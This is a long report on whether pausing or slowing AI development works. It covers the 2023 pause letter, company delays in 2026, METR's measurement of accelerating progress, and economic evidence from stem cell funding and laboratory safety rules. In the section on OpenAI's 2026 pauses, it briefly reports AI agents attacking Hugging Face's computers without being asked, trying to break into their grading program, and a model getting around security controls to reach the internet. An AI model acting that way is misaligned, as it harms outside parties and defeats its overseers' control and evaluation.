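# Can a deliberate slowdown of AI work? Development pauses and the evidence from policies that raise research costs or cut profits

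## What it means to slow a technology, and how the effect is measured

A deliberate slowdown is an attempt to make a technology advance later or more slowly than it otherwise would. Governments have tried this by withholding research money, taxing products and ordering inventors to keep their inventions secret, and scientists have agreed among themselves to stop certain experiments. Their reasons have included concern about pollution or a rival's weapons, moral objections to the research, and a wish for time to study a danger before it arrives.

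Since 2023, the idea of a deliberate slowdown has had serious support in artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2026, AI researchers published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the field (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that the world does not yet have these tools.

In *How to Impede Technological Progress* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy reviewed economic studies of older cases and concluded that policies raising the cost of research had worked "only a bit", while policies cutting the profit from it seemed more effective. Whether that finding is sound, and how far it applies to AI, depends on what counts as slowing a technology and how we can tell that it has happened.

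### Pause, slowdown and moratorium

A pause stops a defined kind of development work for a stated time or until some condition is met. The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

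In a slowdown, or pacing, development continues but new capabilities arrive later than they otherwise would. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants developers to spend more time making each model safe, without halting training or technical progress. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but still argued for slowing it down. Eli Lifland disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown.

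A moratorium is a pause that a whole field or a government adopts for a line of research. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), they asked scientists to hold off voluntarily from two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria a drug resistance that their species did not already have. The other was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. For experiments linking other animal DNA to plasmids, they asked only that nobody undertake them lightly. They also called for a meeting on the hazards, and it took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975.

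A pause and a slowdown need different evidence. An inspector can in principle check whether a lab has stopped a training run, but can't check a slowdown that way, because a slowdown is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. A pause also doesn't always cause a slowdown. If a lab stops for six months while better chips and ideas accumulate, it may end the year roughly where it would have been anyway.

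### Raising the cost or shrinking the reward

Economists sort policies that promote innovation into two kinds. Push policies lower the cost of research, usually through grants or subsidies. Pull policies raise the reward for success, for example through patents or advance orders. A slowdown can reverse either kind. Clancy calls raising the cost of research "reverse push" and reducing the reward "reverse pull". Plainer names are research-cost policy and profit-reduction policy. Research costs include time, so a safety rule that adds weeks of paperwork to an experiment raises them, as does the loss of a grant. Carbon taxes and exposure to lawsuits reduce the reward.

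A simple model, which Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025), in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, take from the economist William Nordhaus, puts both levers into one equation. A firm chooses how much to invest in research, $I$. More investment raises the probability of success, $p(I)$, though by less and less. Success brings a profit $\pi$ in the next period, which the firm discounts at the rate $r$, and the investment costs it $\varphi(I)$, including the effects of tax and the price of outside finance. The firm does best where

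$$p'(I)\,\frac{\pi}{1+r} = \varphi'(I).$$

The left side is what a little more research adds to expected profit, and the right side is what it costs. The firm invests less if a research-cost policy raises the right side or a profit-reduction policy lowers $\pi$.

In this model, doubling the marginal cost of research has the same effect on $I$ as halving the prize, so there is no theoretical reason to expect profit cuts to have the larger effect. If they have done more in practice, the profit-cutting policies may have been stricter (Clancy allows that the research-cost policies in his review may not have been very restrictive). Or the scientists whose costs rose may, like most university researchers, not have been seeking profit as the firm in the model does.

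Bans are extreme cases in this scheme. Forbidding an experiment makes its legal cost prohibitive, and forbidding sale removes most or all of the prize $\pi$. In a voluntary pause, the developer holds $I$ below its most profitable level, but the cost and the prize don't change, so the temptation to resume does not weaken during the pause.

### What would count as success

A slowdown has to pass four tests before it makes sense to say that it works:

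1. Research activity falls in the work that the policy targets.
2. Total progress falls, and not only its place or its kind.
3. The fall lasts.
4. The time gained is useful.

Most studies establish that activity fell, but that alone is weak evidence that a policy slowed a technology. Researchers can switch to related work that the policy doesn't cover, or the work can move to a country or organisation outside the policy's reach. Clancy describes chemistry laboratories that cut back on unfamiliar dangerous compounds after safety rules were tightened, yet published as many papers as before. Whether such substitution is a failure depends on the policy's aim. In this case it helped the university get the safer chemistry it wanted. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter likewise hoped that developers would turn to making existing systems safer and more reliable. But if a policy is meant to delay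 a dangerous capability everywhere, moving the work abroad doesn't serve that aim.

Effects can also fade while the policy stays in force. In 2001 the US government restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated that American work in the field then ran 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level, but most of the shortfall occurred from 2001 to 2003.

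Counting papers cannot show whether the extra time from a slowdown would be useful. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time, as the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that achieving very low risk will take many years of slowdown, so a policy that passed every other test and gained eighteen months could still fall far short.

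### What researchers count

Nobody observes technological progress directly, so researchers count things that accompany it.

Research spending responds early, but it is an input. If each extra dollar adds less to the chance of success than the last, as in the model above, a firm that cuts its budget by a fifth should lose less than a fifth of its expected discoveries, so spending figures will tend to overstate a slowdown.

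A count of papers covers only the open science that researchers choose to publish, and it gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor result. Furman and colleagues used citations instead. They started with a set of core papers on stem cells and tracked the later papers that cited them, taking each citation as a sign that someone was building on the work. They call the measure "highly imperfect (and noisy)", because some citations only describe the field rather than acknowledge work that the paper relied on.

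Patents are closer to commerce. According to Clancy, in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, firms with at least one patent perform more than 90 per cent of American research and development, yet manufacturers say that they patent only about half of their new products. He regards patents as a biased sample of invention, though a fairly good one in pharmaceuticals. Patent counts also depend on the Patent Office's capacity to process applications. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, traced the drop in US patents granted during the 1970s to tight budgets at the office. Anyone who had evaluated an anti-innovation policy of that decade by counting grants could have mistaken the effect of a staffing problem for the effect of the policy.

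Studies of medicines also count the new drugs entering Phase 1 trials, the first tests in people, and the drugs that are approved. Phase 1 entries show what firms are willing to start, though many of these drugs are never approved. Approvals count finished products, but they come late. Filson and colleagues warn that drug development can take decades to respond fully to a change in revenue.

Researchers usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. An index combines the scores from many benchmarks on one scale. A task-length measure is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes at a set success rate, often 50 per cent. Both measure capability rather than effort, which helps because the industry keeps much of its research private. But once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, the score stops rising whether or not progress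 has slowed. A developer that delays its releases but continues its research will also look slower than it is. Test tasks are also tidier than real work. In autumn 2025 the Center for AI Safety described a new benchmark built from real freelance-style projects in fields such as architecture and video game development. The best AI agent could fully automate 2.5 per cent of them, although such systems already scored highly on narrower tests. That figure is now old, but the gap between the two kinds of test is the reason to be careful with any single score.

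### Finding the missing research

Suppose two similar fields each publish 100 papers a year, and a government restricts one of them. Three years later, the restricted field publishes 120 papers a year and the other publishes 200. If the restricted field would otherwise have grown as much as the other, the policy reduced its output by 80 papers a year, or 40 per cent of the expected 200. A before-and-after comparison would miss this reduction, because the restricted field's output still rose by 20.

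Difference-in-differences estimates a policy's effect as the change in an affected group minus the change in a similar unaffected group. Furman and colleagues compared citations to stem cell papers with citations to papers on RNA interference, a biology breakthrough from the same period that the funding rules did not affect. They also compared American with foreign researchers. They set three conditions for a comparison group: the policy must not affect it, it must have resembled the restricted field beforehand, and afterwards it must follow the path the restricted field would have taken without the policy. Nobody can observe that path, so they recommend talking to scientists in both fields as well as analysing the data. They also want the policy to be unexpected, because researchers who see it coming change their behaviour early. An AI developer with notice of a pause, for example, has a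 reason to hurry its largest training run.

Substitution is a particular problem for this method. Suppose 20 of the 200 papers in the unrestricted field came from people whom the policy had driven out of the restricted one, and that both fields would have published 180 without the policy. The restricted field's 120 papers are then 33 per cent below what it would have published, rather than 40 per cent. Total output fell by 11 per cent, from 360 papers to 320, so a study could correctly report a 40 per cent gap between the fields and still be badly wrong about total progress.

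It is hard to find a comparison group for AI. Frontier developers, those working near the highest capability reached so far, use much the same chips and methods, and a slowdown that bound all of them would leave no unaffected group to compare them with. An evaluator would have to project the earlier trend forward and measure how far progress fell below it. Filson and colleagues distrust that approach in medicine because the result includes the effects of anything else that happens at the same time. If a chip shortage began in the month after a treaty, for example, the slowdown it caused would look like an effect of the treaty.

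### Elasticity

To apply an effect measured for one policy to another of a different size, economists use an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for each 1 per cent change in another. Filson and colleagues put the typical long-run elasticity of drug innovation with respect to US revenue between 0.25 and 1.5. At those elasticities, a 10 per cent fall in expected revenue would reduce innovation by 2.5 to 15 per cent. A field with 40 trial starts a year would then have between 34 and 39.

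A single estimate of elasticity may not hold in every case. A price cap that lowers a drug's price to its production cost leaves no profit, so research stops altogether even though the price has fallen by less than 100 per cent. Deep cuts can therefore have a higher elasticity than shallow ones. The first response may also be larger than the lasting one, because when some firms drop out, those that remain can expect less competition, which makes research attractive again. Estimates drawn from modest changes in revenue are also a poor guide to much larger changes, which serious proposals to slow AI would probably involve.

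### From lower output to delay

People who want a slowdown usually want time, and a percentage fall in output is not yet an amount of time. The conversion is short. Suppose that a piece of work would take $T$ years at the ordinary rate, and a policy lowers output by a share $s$. Each year now delivers only $1-s$ of a normal year's progress, so the work takes

$$\frac{T}{1-s}$$

years. For work that would have taken ten years:

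| Fall in output | Years needed | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Delay grows faster than the fall in pace that causes it. A 40 per cent fall causes six times as much delay as a 10 per cent fall. Based on the drug elasticities above, a 10 per cent loss of revenue would delay ten years' work by between three and 21 months.

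This assumes that output stays lower until the work is done. If output drops by 40 per cent for three years and then recovers, the delay is 1.2 years instead of 6.7.

The formula also assumes that each normal year adds the same amount of progress. AI developers' effective compute (the computing power they can use, multiplied by the efficiency of their methods) has instead been compounding, which requires a different calculation. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and the goal is ten doublings away. A "40 per cent reduction" delays the goal by about nine months if it removes 40 per cent of the quantity once and the yearly doubling continues. It delays the goal by 6.7 years if it lowers the pace from one doubling a year to 0.6. If AI systems do part of the research that improves them, the pace depends on how far progress has already gone, and neither figure applies.

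## The 2023 pause letter and the pauses AI companies have made since

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

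### What the letter asked of AI labs

The 2023 letter asked only for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Labs could have kept working on systems up to that level, and people could have kept using existing products, so the pause would have restricted only the few companies able to build more powerful systems.

An inspector can't measure how powerful a model is before it exists. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, suggested using compute instead, meaning the amount of calculation used in a training run. A pause could apply to every run above some threshold. The FAQs gave no figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so a rival lab that wanted to comply could only have guessed the threshold.

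The signatories wanted all the key developers to take part, but their letter contains no method for checking that a lab had stopped. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly, and no government did so.

Six months was also too short for the work the pause was supposed to allow. The letter listed six tasks for governments, including tracking large pools of computing power, and the institute conceded that these would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped a pause would get competing companies to talk to each other and would channel political will. It cited the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent.

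The institute believed that the people running the labs would like a pause themselves but felt competitive pressure to keep training, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. It also did not expect other countries to overtake the labs that paused, because six months was too short to catch up.

This argument works only for a pause that everyone joins. If three labs are level and all of them stop for six months, they are still level at the end, but a lab that stops alone ends up six months behind. The letter offered labs no incentive to pause first, and no government backed its threat of a moratorium, which might have forced them all to pause together.

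### Thirty thousand signatures and no pause

By the end of March 2023 the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors among the signatories. The total later passed 30,000. Apart from Bengio and Russell, the best-known signatories included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The letter had leaked on social media before the institute was ready to publish it widely, and pranksters or opponents added the names of people who had never signed. The institute then tightened its checks. It also acknowledged that some real signatories disagreed with parts of the text.

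No company paused. A year later, Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the institute that organised the letter, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre 2024) that the companies had "if anything" sped up, with vast investments in the infrastructure to train larger systems. A policy can slow a technology only if it reduces the activity it targets, and the letter did not reduce AI development.

The letter's organisers argue that it changed the debate. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists what happened in the following six months: the European Union strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress held hearings on large-scale risks, the White House called emergency meetings, and polls found that Americans preferred a slowdown. By March 2024, Aguirre could also point to President Biden's order that developers share safety test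 results with the government, a declaration on safe development signed by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Parliament's passage of the AI Act.

It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The EU already had a draft law to strengthen. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made AI front-page news in the same months, and legislators might have held hearings without any letter. The most direct link the institute could point to was with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, which used the letter to press its member states for faster progress on its AI ethics principles. That is a modest achievement compared with a pause in training. But the letter did well by the standard of Tallinn, who said he had signed it to make the fears of AI experts known and to see how people responded.

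Some signatories were less satisfied. After six months, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained of plenty of talk but "not enough action". Legislators had passed nothing new, and no large company had committed to being open about its training data. Later laws and orders addressed part of this complaint, though Aguirre thought the technology had advanced faster than the regulation.

Amodei makes a more basic objection, that the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to use the extra time well. He compares such a pause to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is plausible for technical research. But the signatories also wanted outside audits, government oversight and public tracking of computing power, and setting those up doesn't require a dangerous model. If that work had started in 2023, outsiders would now be better able to check the pauses that companies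 began to announce in 2026.

Aguirre concluded from the first year that even the careful companies meant to keep experimenting until the experiments became clearly dangerous, and only then consider a pause.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from its safety policy. By June it had pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary at Tech Trenches, argued that Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge because at least one rival will never slow down.

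During the same months, Anthropic was holding back a finished model, Claude Mythos, which it announced in April and described as too dangerous for the public. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to it on the day of the announcement. Amodei later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

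Holding back a release is different from pausing development, because the developer's own researchers can use the model while customers wait. Anthropic's researchers do use unreleased models in their work. A four-month hold therefore loses the company sales and perhaps harms its reputation, but it may hardly slow the research that leads to the next model.

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for tools to slow the field down. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 letter, they did not ask AI companies to stop work on a given date.

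A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) then attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading their performance. OpenAI paused some of its work in August and again in September. In the September pause, it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls and gained access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The company also shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

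Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He wanted a slowdown partly because of the Hugging Face attack, and feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Anthropic immediately committed to only one of his three steps, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments.

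On 30 November, in the second part of the essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a broad body of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted to secure its model weights better (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) and to improve alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. He says no incident prompted the decision.

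The delay has large exemptions. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues inside Anthropic, and that Amodei concedes in a note to the essay that this will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. The company can also keep training its existing models. Alongside the delay, it is holding back the general release of some frontier models until it can detect misuse better. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

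Anthropic has also partly described how it is using the time. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company moved dozens of people from the teams that train and run its models to security, alignment and monitoring, and is now moving well over 100 to the same areas. It set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also reviewing its training data.

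Aguirre's prediction fits OpenAI, which stopped after its models had done something alarming. It fits Anthropic less well if Amodei's account of a precautionary delay is right. Neither company waited for a government or for its rivals, which is not what one would have expected from the coordination argument of 2023. However, both stopped for much less than six months.

### What came out in the meantime

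Google did not visibly slow down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, came first on a coding index run by the firm Artificial Analysis. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick spoke of early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

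Anthropic kept releasing models too. The dates below come from Tech Trenches, except for Google's, which is from Freedom Bunker.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for the industry to slow down |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus mentions a delay to pretraining |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
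| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the delay in his essay |

These releases are weak evidence for or against the pauses having an effect. A developer finishes most of the work on a model before the public sees it, so the models released in October and November reflect decisions from the spring and summer. If Anthropic's delay affects releases, the effect should appear in 2027. Google kept up its output while Anthropic and OpenAI held some work back, but that doesn't show that Google took advantage of the pauses or would have been slower without them.

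### Faster progress during the calls for a slowdown

The rate at which models improve, including unreleased ones, is a better measure than releases. Outsiders had almost no information about unreleased models until November 2026, when METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of a long visit to Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the visit lasted from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

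METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onwards as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering its other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

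METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the scores in other ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later growth look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

The result also depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator thezvi points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument no longer works once the internal models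 are included. Outsiders who follow only public scores could therefore miss an acceleration or a slowdown.

This evidence does not show that the November delay failed, because METR left Anthropic at the end of October, before the delay began. METR measured the period when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asking the industry to slow down, and Anthropic sped up during that period. He had said that pacing did not mean halting training, so finishing a large model that autumn did not break a promise. But his September essay brought no measurable slowdown at Anthropic.

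We can work out roughly how large the delay is beside the acceleration. Suppose that Anthropic improves its models at 1.9 times the old pace, and that it stops all work for six weeks of a year. It then does 46 weeks' work instead of 52, and the year's progress comes to

$$1.9 \times \frac{46}{52} \approx 1.7$$

times what it would have been at the old pace. To get all the way back to the old pace, the company would have to stop for about 25 weeks in every year. If the true figure is only 1.3, a six-week stop still leaves the year about 15 per cent faster than before. The stop would cancel the acceleration only at 1.1, the lowest of METR's alternative results.

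This calculation overstates the delay's effect, because Anthropic put off one large training run and did not stop all work. If the run starts in January and everything afterwards goes at the usual speed, each later model arrives at most six weeks late and the pace of development doesn't change. Some of the delay may also be made up if better methods and spare chips accumulate in the meantime, an effect known as overhang. Moving more than 100 people off work to make models more capable could have a longer effect than the delay, because they stay in their new roles after January.

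How much that transfer slows Anthropic depends on where the acceleration comes from. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80 per cent, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not. The models mostly assist human researchers rather than work alone. Staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR calls this kind of evidence very hard to interpret. If a company's researchers were really twelve times as productive at everything that matters, it would probably be improving its models by more than a factor of two.

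But if METR is even roughly right about the source of the acceleration, a delay in pretraining leaves its main cause in place. Anthropic's researchers can still use the models it finished by October for the smaller-scale research that the delay allows. They only go without the next, presumably stronger, assistant for six weeks. The delay would slow progress more if better models already sped up research a lot, because each late model would then delay the next one too.

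In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers found no significant bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Readers cannot verify this themselves, because the researchers say Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. They add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check.

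That defence is reasonable up to a point, but it makes a slowdown hard to monitor. Much of the evidence that would show whether a company is slowing down would also help its rivals speed up.

### Why outsiders can't check a delay

Outsiders cannot measure the delay to Anthropic's next model because they can confirm neither the original start date nor the actual one. The company never published a schedule with a November start, and nobody outside the company will see the run begin in January. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the plan and the delay.

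An evaluator who could watch the company's computers could record when the run actually started, say 10 January. But the planned start might have slipped anyway because chips arrived late, the data wasn't ready or an earlier experiment failed. If the run would have slipped to the middle of December regardless, even a sincere decision to put safety first caused less than four weeks of delay. If Anthropic had always meant to spend the winter on something else, the decision caused no delay.

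A reader called Archimedes raised this possibility under StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, suggesting that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would now spend its time and compute on the later stages of training, as in any normal cycle. Nothing in the public record rules that out. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that after such a public statement, a company that was secretly racing ahead would have to expect a whistleblower. That risk offers some protection against an outright lie, but less against a company presenting its existing schedule as a pause, which an employee might not even consider dishonest.

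The one piece of partly independent evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic had to file with the US authorities before selling shares to the public. In the version of 26 October, the company already stated that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even the sceptical writer at Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. The filing also predates the announcement by five weeks, so Amodei did not invent the delay for his essay. But outsiders can't learn from it what the original date was or how firm it was.

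A developer could make its delays much easier to check by giving an outside evaluator its training plans in advance, including the size of each run, and explaining any later changes. It might pad the plans, since a schedule with two spare months would let it announce a two-month "delay" and still finish when it expected to. But an evaluator who had watched several runs would know how closely the company usually kept to its schedules.

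The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September might eventually fill this role, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the commitment but reports that the labs are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property. McCandlish gave much the same reason for the redactions in METR's report.

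Thresholds have a similar weakness when the company itself decides whether it has crossed one. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A commitment to slow down at a certain level of capability would face the same disagreement, and much more money would depend on the answer.

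### The charge of commercial motive

Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest share offering on record. Eleven days later Amodei announced the delay. The writer at Tech Trenches sees this as part of an old pattern in which warnings about dangerous AI come in the same week as a product launch or a round of financing. He admits that he can't prove anyone planned the timing. But he notes that the delay was disclosed to investors as a risk in October, and that by the end of November it was being treated as evidence of leadership on safety. He adds that the products that bring in money that quarter came out on time.

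Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, but this is weak evidence that investors were unconcerned. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of the essay. The prospectus had also already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so only part of the news was new.

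Amodei answers that delays reduce the company's lead. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. He also says that Anthropic has several times in its history given up revenue or a good part of its lead to act on its mission. The prospectus supports him in principle, since it warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

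Mythos is the best candidate for a real sacrifice. Four months without a general release is a long time in this market, and Anthropic did not turn it into a publicity campaign. Amodei wrote about the cost only in October, in what Tech Trenches calls a defensive post. The six-week delay is harder to judge. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the lost time the smaller-scale research will recover, and the company may have had other reasons to start a huge training run in the new year, having just hired and reorganised for a stock market listing.

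Both explanations could be true. Amodei argues openly that responsible behaviour is in a company's interest, because it attracts recruits and customers and pushes other companies to copy it. On LessWrong, RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's position as rational for a company that wants every frontier lab to slow down, itself included, but thinks that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. Under either explanation, Anthropic will accept delays that lose it part of a lead but refuse those that would lose it its place near the front. Six weeks fits within that limit, but the 25 weeks a year needed to undo METR's central estimate almost certainly would not. Amodei says the delay will continue past January if the work on security and alignment falls short by then, and Anthropic itself will judge whether it has.

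## Making research more expensive: stem cells, laboratory safety and the tax treatment of research

Anthropic set the length of its own delay and can end it at any time. A government that wants a slowdown to last can instead make research more expensive and let each laboratory or company decide what it can no longer afford. Economists have studied how researchers responded to three American policies that raised research costs: a limit on public money for stem cell research, new safety rules in chemistry laboratories, and a tax change that Congress never expected to take effect. Only the stem cell limit was intended to slow research.

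### Why a higher cost should reduce research

Suppose a firm has five possible projects. Each costs $10 million, and the firm expects them to earn $30 million, $20 million, $14 million, $11.5 million and $10.5 million. All five are worth doing. If a new rule adds 10 per cent to the cost of each, the fifth no longer pays and the firm drops it. The firm runs 20 per cent fewer projects but loses only about 12 per cent of its expected earnings, because it drops the least profitable project first.

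This works only if the cost rises with the amount of research. A compulsory safety course takes a chemist the same number of hours whether she later runs ten experiments or a hundred, so once she has taken it, her next experiment takes no more time or money than before. A one-time requirement like that reduces research only if it makes someone give up research altogether or uses up time and money that they can't replace.

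The example also assumes that the firm can borrow for any project worth doing. Many young firms can't, and an early tax bill can stop them from starting a project that would have paid for itself. University scientists, who mostly aren't seeking profit, have good reason to look for other funding if they lose one source.

### The 2001 limit on stem cell money

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. The cells came from embryos, and since 1995 Congress had barred federal money for research that created or destroyed human embryos, so Thomson used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. In August 2000, near the end of the Clinton administration, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited grant proposals for work on existing cell lines. The Bush administration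 froze the process before anyone received a grant.

President Bush announced in August 2001 that scientists could use federal money to study existing stem cell lines, but not to create or study new ones. They could still use private, state or local money for any of this work. However, a scientist with a federal grant for the old lines who also worked on new ones had to run two physically separate laboratories. The old lines were a poor substitute for new ones because the mouse cells used to grow them had contaminated most of them, making them unsuitable for treating patients.

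Furman and colleagues took their core stem cell papers from an NIH report published that June. Their model controlled for each paper's age, because older papers collect citations at a different rate from new ones, and for the calendar year. Clancy compares their yearly results with a baseline that includes the RNA interference papers and foreign citations. Before 2001, American citations to the stem cell papers ran at about 80 per cent of the baseline, though the margin of error included 100 per cent. From 2001 they fell to about 40 per cent. By 2004 they may have returned to their old level, although the policy had not changed.

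Over roughly three years, the estimated shortfall adds up to a little more than one year's worth of expected American work. The worldwide loss was smaller because laboratories in Britain, Israel and several Asian countries continued their research.

Even the one-year figure needs some care, because the policy is an odd example of a cost increase. It gave American scientists their first clear route to federal money for this research, but less support than the previous administration had led them to expect. Also, the authors estimate that a paper takes six months to a year from the start of the project to publication, so few papers published in 2001 can reflect a decision announced that August. They attribute the early part of the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election. If they are right, some of the fall would have happened under a more generous policy as well.

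The comparison may also exaggerate the loss if laboratories abroad took up questions that Americans had dropped, since that would have raised the baseline. The method might miss the work of a scientist who found an entirely new way of producing stem cells and so had no reason to cite the old papers.

Still, this is a large fall for a policy that banned no research. Scientists had other sources of money, but arranging it took time. Furman and colleagues think that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the decision. State money came too late to explain the recovery, since New Jersey, the first state to pay out research grants, did so in December 2005. The recovery came mainly from leading universities and from American scientists with foreign partners. Withholding government money seems able to delay research for about as long as determined researchers take to find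 other funding.

### Laboratory safety after a death at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was drawing a highly flammable chemical into a syringe when the plunger came out and the chemical caught fire. She was not wearing a protective coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later. Prosecutors eventually charged the university's regents and the professor who ran the laboratory. The professor faced up to four and a half years in prison.

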